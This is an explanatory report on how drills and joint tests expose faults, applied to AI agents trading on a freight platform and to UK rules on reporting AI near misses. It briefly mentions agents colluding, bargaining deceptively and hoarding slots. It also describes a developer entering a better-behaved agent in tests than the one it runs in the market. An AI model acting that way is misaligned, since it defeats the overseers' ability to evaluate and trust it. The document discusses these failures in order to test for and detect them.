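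The test flights alone could not have proved the engines reliable enough. For 180-minute approval, the guidance expected no more than about 0.02 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours. If each flight lasted two hours, 1,000 flights with two engines would give 4,000 engine hours, and having no shutdowns in that time would rule out only rates above 0.75, nearly 40 times the permitted rate. The approval therefore also rested on ten years of flying similar aircraft and on the analysis of past faults. The tests were good at finding early defects but poor at finding those that develop slowly. In 1997 British Airways temporarily withdrew its 777s from transatlantic routes because gearbox bearings in their General Electric engines were wearing out, although those engines had also passed a long test programme.

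Every two years since 2011, NERC has run GridEx, an exercise in which North American power companies and government agencies respond to simulated cyber and physical attacks while the real grid runs as usual. In November 2015 about 4,400 people from 364 organisations took part. NERC had started the exercise four years before the first confirmed blackout caused by a cyberattack, when hackers cut off electricity in western Ukraine in December 2015.

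GridEx has mainly uncovered weaknesses in communication. In its reports, NERC has repeatedly called for companies to share information faster with one another and with governments, and to arrange backup ways to communicate in case telephone and internet links fail. The freight platform's staff would have the same difficulty communicating in a dispute between firms. But nobody disconnects a real power line during GridEx, so it can't show whether the equipment would work. Nor does a list of lessons measure how participants would perform in a real attack.

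Engineers who run large computer systems go further and break parts of them on purpose while customers are using them. Netflix's Chaos Monkey program switches off its servers at random during working hours, when engineers are present to respond. In September 2014 Amazon, which rents Netflix its servers, had to restart many of them to fix a security flaw. According to Netflix, 218 of its more than 2,700 database servers restarted and 22 of those did not come back online. Its software replaced them, and viewers noticed no interruption.

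Google's drills have uncovered faults in the safeguards themselves. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2016), a book by the company's engineers, describes a drill in which a team blocked access to one database out of a hundred to find hidden dependencies on it. Within minutes, staff and customers lost access to important systems. The engineers tried to undo the change, but the undo procedure failed because nobody had tested it. They restored access within about an hour, and Google now tests such procedures before any large drill. The freight platform's engineers should likewise rehearse the restart on a test copy before they trip the live breaker.

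Facebook's six-hour outage in October 2021 shows the benefit and limits of drills. A faulty maintenance command disconnected the company's data centres from one another. Facebook had often rehearsed losing a service, a data centre or a whole region, but never the network that joined them. During the recovery, engineers knew from the drills that a sudden return of traffic and electricity demand could cause new crashes, so they brought services back in stages.

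These three companies described their own drills, and none compared its system with a similar one that had not been drilled. Still, their most serious findings all concerned undoing a change, restarting or communicating. A designer who checks only whether a safeguard trips would miss such problems.

### Testing with other firms' agents

Netflix and Google could break their own systems because they owned them. The freight platform's engineers don't own the buying agents or the hauliers' agents, and each developer can test only its own. Reid and colleagues call this the joint evaluation gap. They would prefer to address it with an agreement that requires every participant to join exercises in a shared test environment, which approximates real conditions and records what the agents do. Clearing houses already rehearse a member's default with traders from other firms.

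On the freight platform, 200 developers and 300 hauliers make 60,000 possible pairs. Testing the pairs one at a time, for a minute each, would take 1,000 hours. If all the agents take part at once and each developer's agent changes haulier every minute, 300 rounds cover every pair in five hours. This is enough to find pairs that read "deadline" differently or wait for each other to commit. Hoarding and mass switching happen only when many buyers use the same board at once, so the exercise should end with a simulated storm involving everyone.

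The participants also need a reason to behave as they would in business. According to Reid and colleagues, failures such as collusion and deceptive bargaining arise only when the agents' goals really diverge. If every agent tries to make the exercise succeed, none will hoard, so the platform could give each agent a budget, a set of loads and a score based only on its own shipper's results.

A developer might still enter a better-behaved version of its agent than the one it runs in the market. The platform can compare the agent's conduct in the exercise with its live records. If the agent holds one slot per load in the exercise but three in the market, the platform can treat it as untested. Reid and colleagues would have participants share the results, but developers may be reluctant to show competitors how their agents bargain. The platform could limit sharing to the failures and the messages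 that led to them, and leave out prices.

Where nobody provides a shared environment, or a firm doesn't know in advance whom its agent will meet, Reid and colleagues suggest that the firm test against a range of plausible partners it builds itself, which could include copies of its own agent. They regard this as weaker, because the result depends on the firm's assumptions about how other firms build their agents. Copies are especially poor at exposing misunderstandings. If a buying agent is tested against a copy of itself playing the haulier, both will take "deadline" to mean the arrival time, and they will pass the test. A firm can improve the test by using different language models for the partners, giving them conflicting instructions, and making some of them slow, faulty or dishonest.

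Either kind of test can include faults. Reid and colleagues recommend injecting faults such as late replies, garbled messages or contradictory results where one agent hands work to another, then measuring whether the system contains, amplifies or recovers from them. They advise starting with a few agents that can do little and expanding gradually. A small trial also has to shrink the market, because ten buyers that each take three slots would hold only 1% of a board of 3,000 but all of a board of 30.

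Even in a good test environment, engineers have to repeat each run many times, because the possible states of a system multiply as agents join, agents adapt to one another, and the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. If an hour of simulated trading costs £2 per agent in model fees, 60 one-hour runs with 1,000 agents cost £120,000. Reid and colleagues say that researchers simplify their simulations for such reasons, which leaves a wide gap between what they test and what happens in use.

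Firms currently rely more on promises than on joint tests. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 81% of British financial firms surveyed by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts for the most important AI systems they bought. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants evaluators to build sandboxes for testing how agents interact with other systems, including under conflict, collusion and hostile influence.

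### After the first real trips

The first time the breaker trips outside a drill, the platform's engineers should save the record from an hour before the trip to an hour after reopening, and compare it with what the drills led them to expect. If agents placed holds twice as fast as the test agents did, the engineers should correct the simulation as well as the threshold.

A single event is weak evidence for a large change. If engineers raise a threshold after a needless halt, it may be too high for the next scramble, so they should replay earlier busy days and the drills against any new setting before they adopt it. They also need to repeat the tests when developers replace the models behind many agents. British regulators seem to be moving towards similar testing. The FCA expects firms to stress-test their AI systems and keep fallback options, and it considers that agents need continuous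 assurance, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The FCA also criticised firms that had not adapted their monitoring as their systems changed.

Near misses provide more data than trips because there are more of them. Suppose a breaker trips when 60% of slots are on hold, and the share passes 30% on 40 days in a year and 45% on 8 days. The number of days falls to a fifth with that 15-point rise, so if the pattern continues, the share will pass 60% on about 1.6 days a year. If the designers planned for one crisis every two years, the breaker may trip about three times as often as they expected. A magnet effect would make this estimate too low.

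Some near misses leave no trace on the platform. A developer may notice that its agent nearly paid a haulier twice and fix the problem without reporting it. Reid and colleagues point out that public databases capture failures mostly after the harm has become public, that firms fear for their reputations, and that nobody collects the subtler failures firms find internally. Aviation has dealt with this reluctance to report since 1976 by having pilots and controllers send reports to NASA, which removes the names. The FAA generally does not penalise an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days.

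The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) wants firms to report near misses involving AI. Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, set out its approach on 19 October 2026 in a speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026). Legal 500 reports that the FCA will extend its existing rules on major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses, and that Rusu called near-miss reporting for agents a priority for regulators as well as for national security. The Paypers says that firms' reporting must cover these events, which could mean that the FCA expects this of firms but is not changing its rules. Neither account says when the reporting would begin.

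If the rules do change, the change will be substantial. The FCA's *PS26/2*, published in March 2026, sets new requirements for reporting operational incidents, which apply to banks, insurers, payment companies, exchanges and other firms from 18 March 2027. *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, explains that firms will not usually have to report near misses. The regulator would therefore be widening requirements that have not yet taken effect.

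The wider British plan is vaguer. On 12 October the government said that, as part of its work on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, it would look at how organisations can identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. It said it would settle the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators concerned (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the proposal had no timetable and placed no obligation on AI developers (Woollacott, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*, 2026).

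The FCA's rules would not cover a freight platform, so its operator would have to put near-miss reporting into the terms that buyers and hauliers accept. The terms could give each developer a day to report any case in which its agent broke its own limits, started the fallback protocol by mistake, or avoided a loss only because a person was watching. The platform could remove the developer's name before sharing the report with the others, and waive the penalty for a breach that the developer reported itself. It could then add each new kind of near miss to the next joint exercise.
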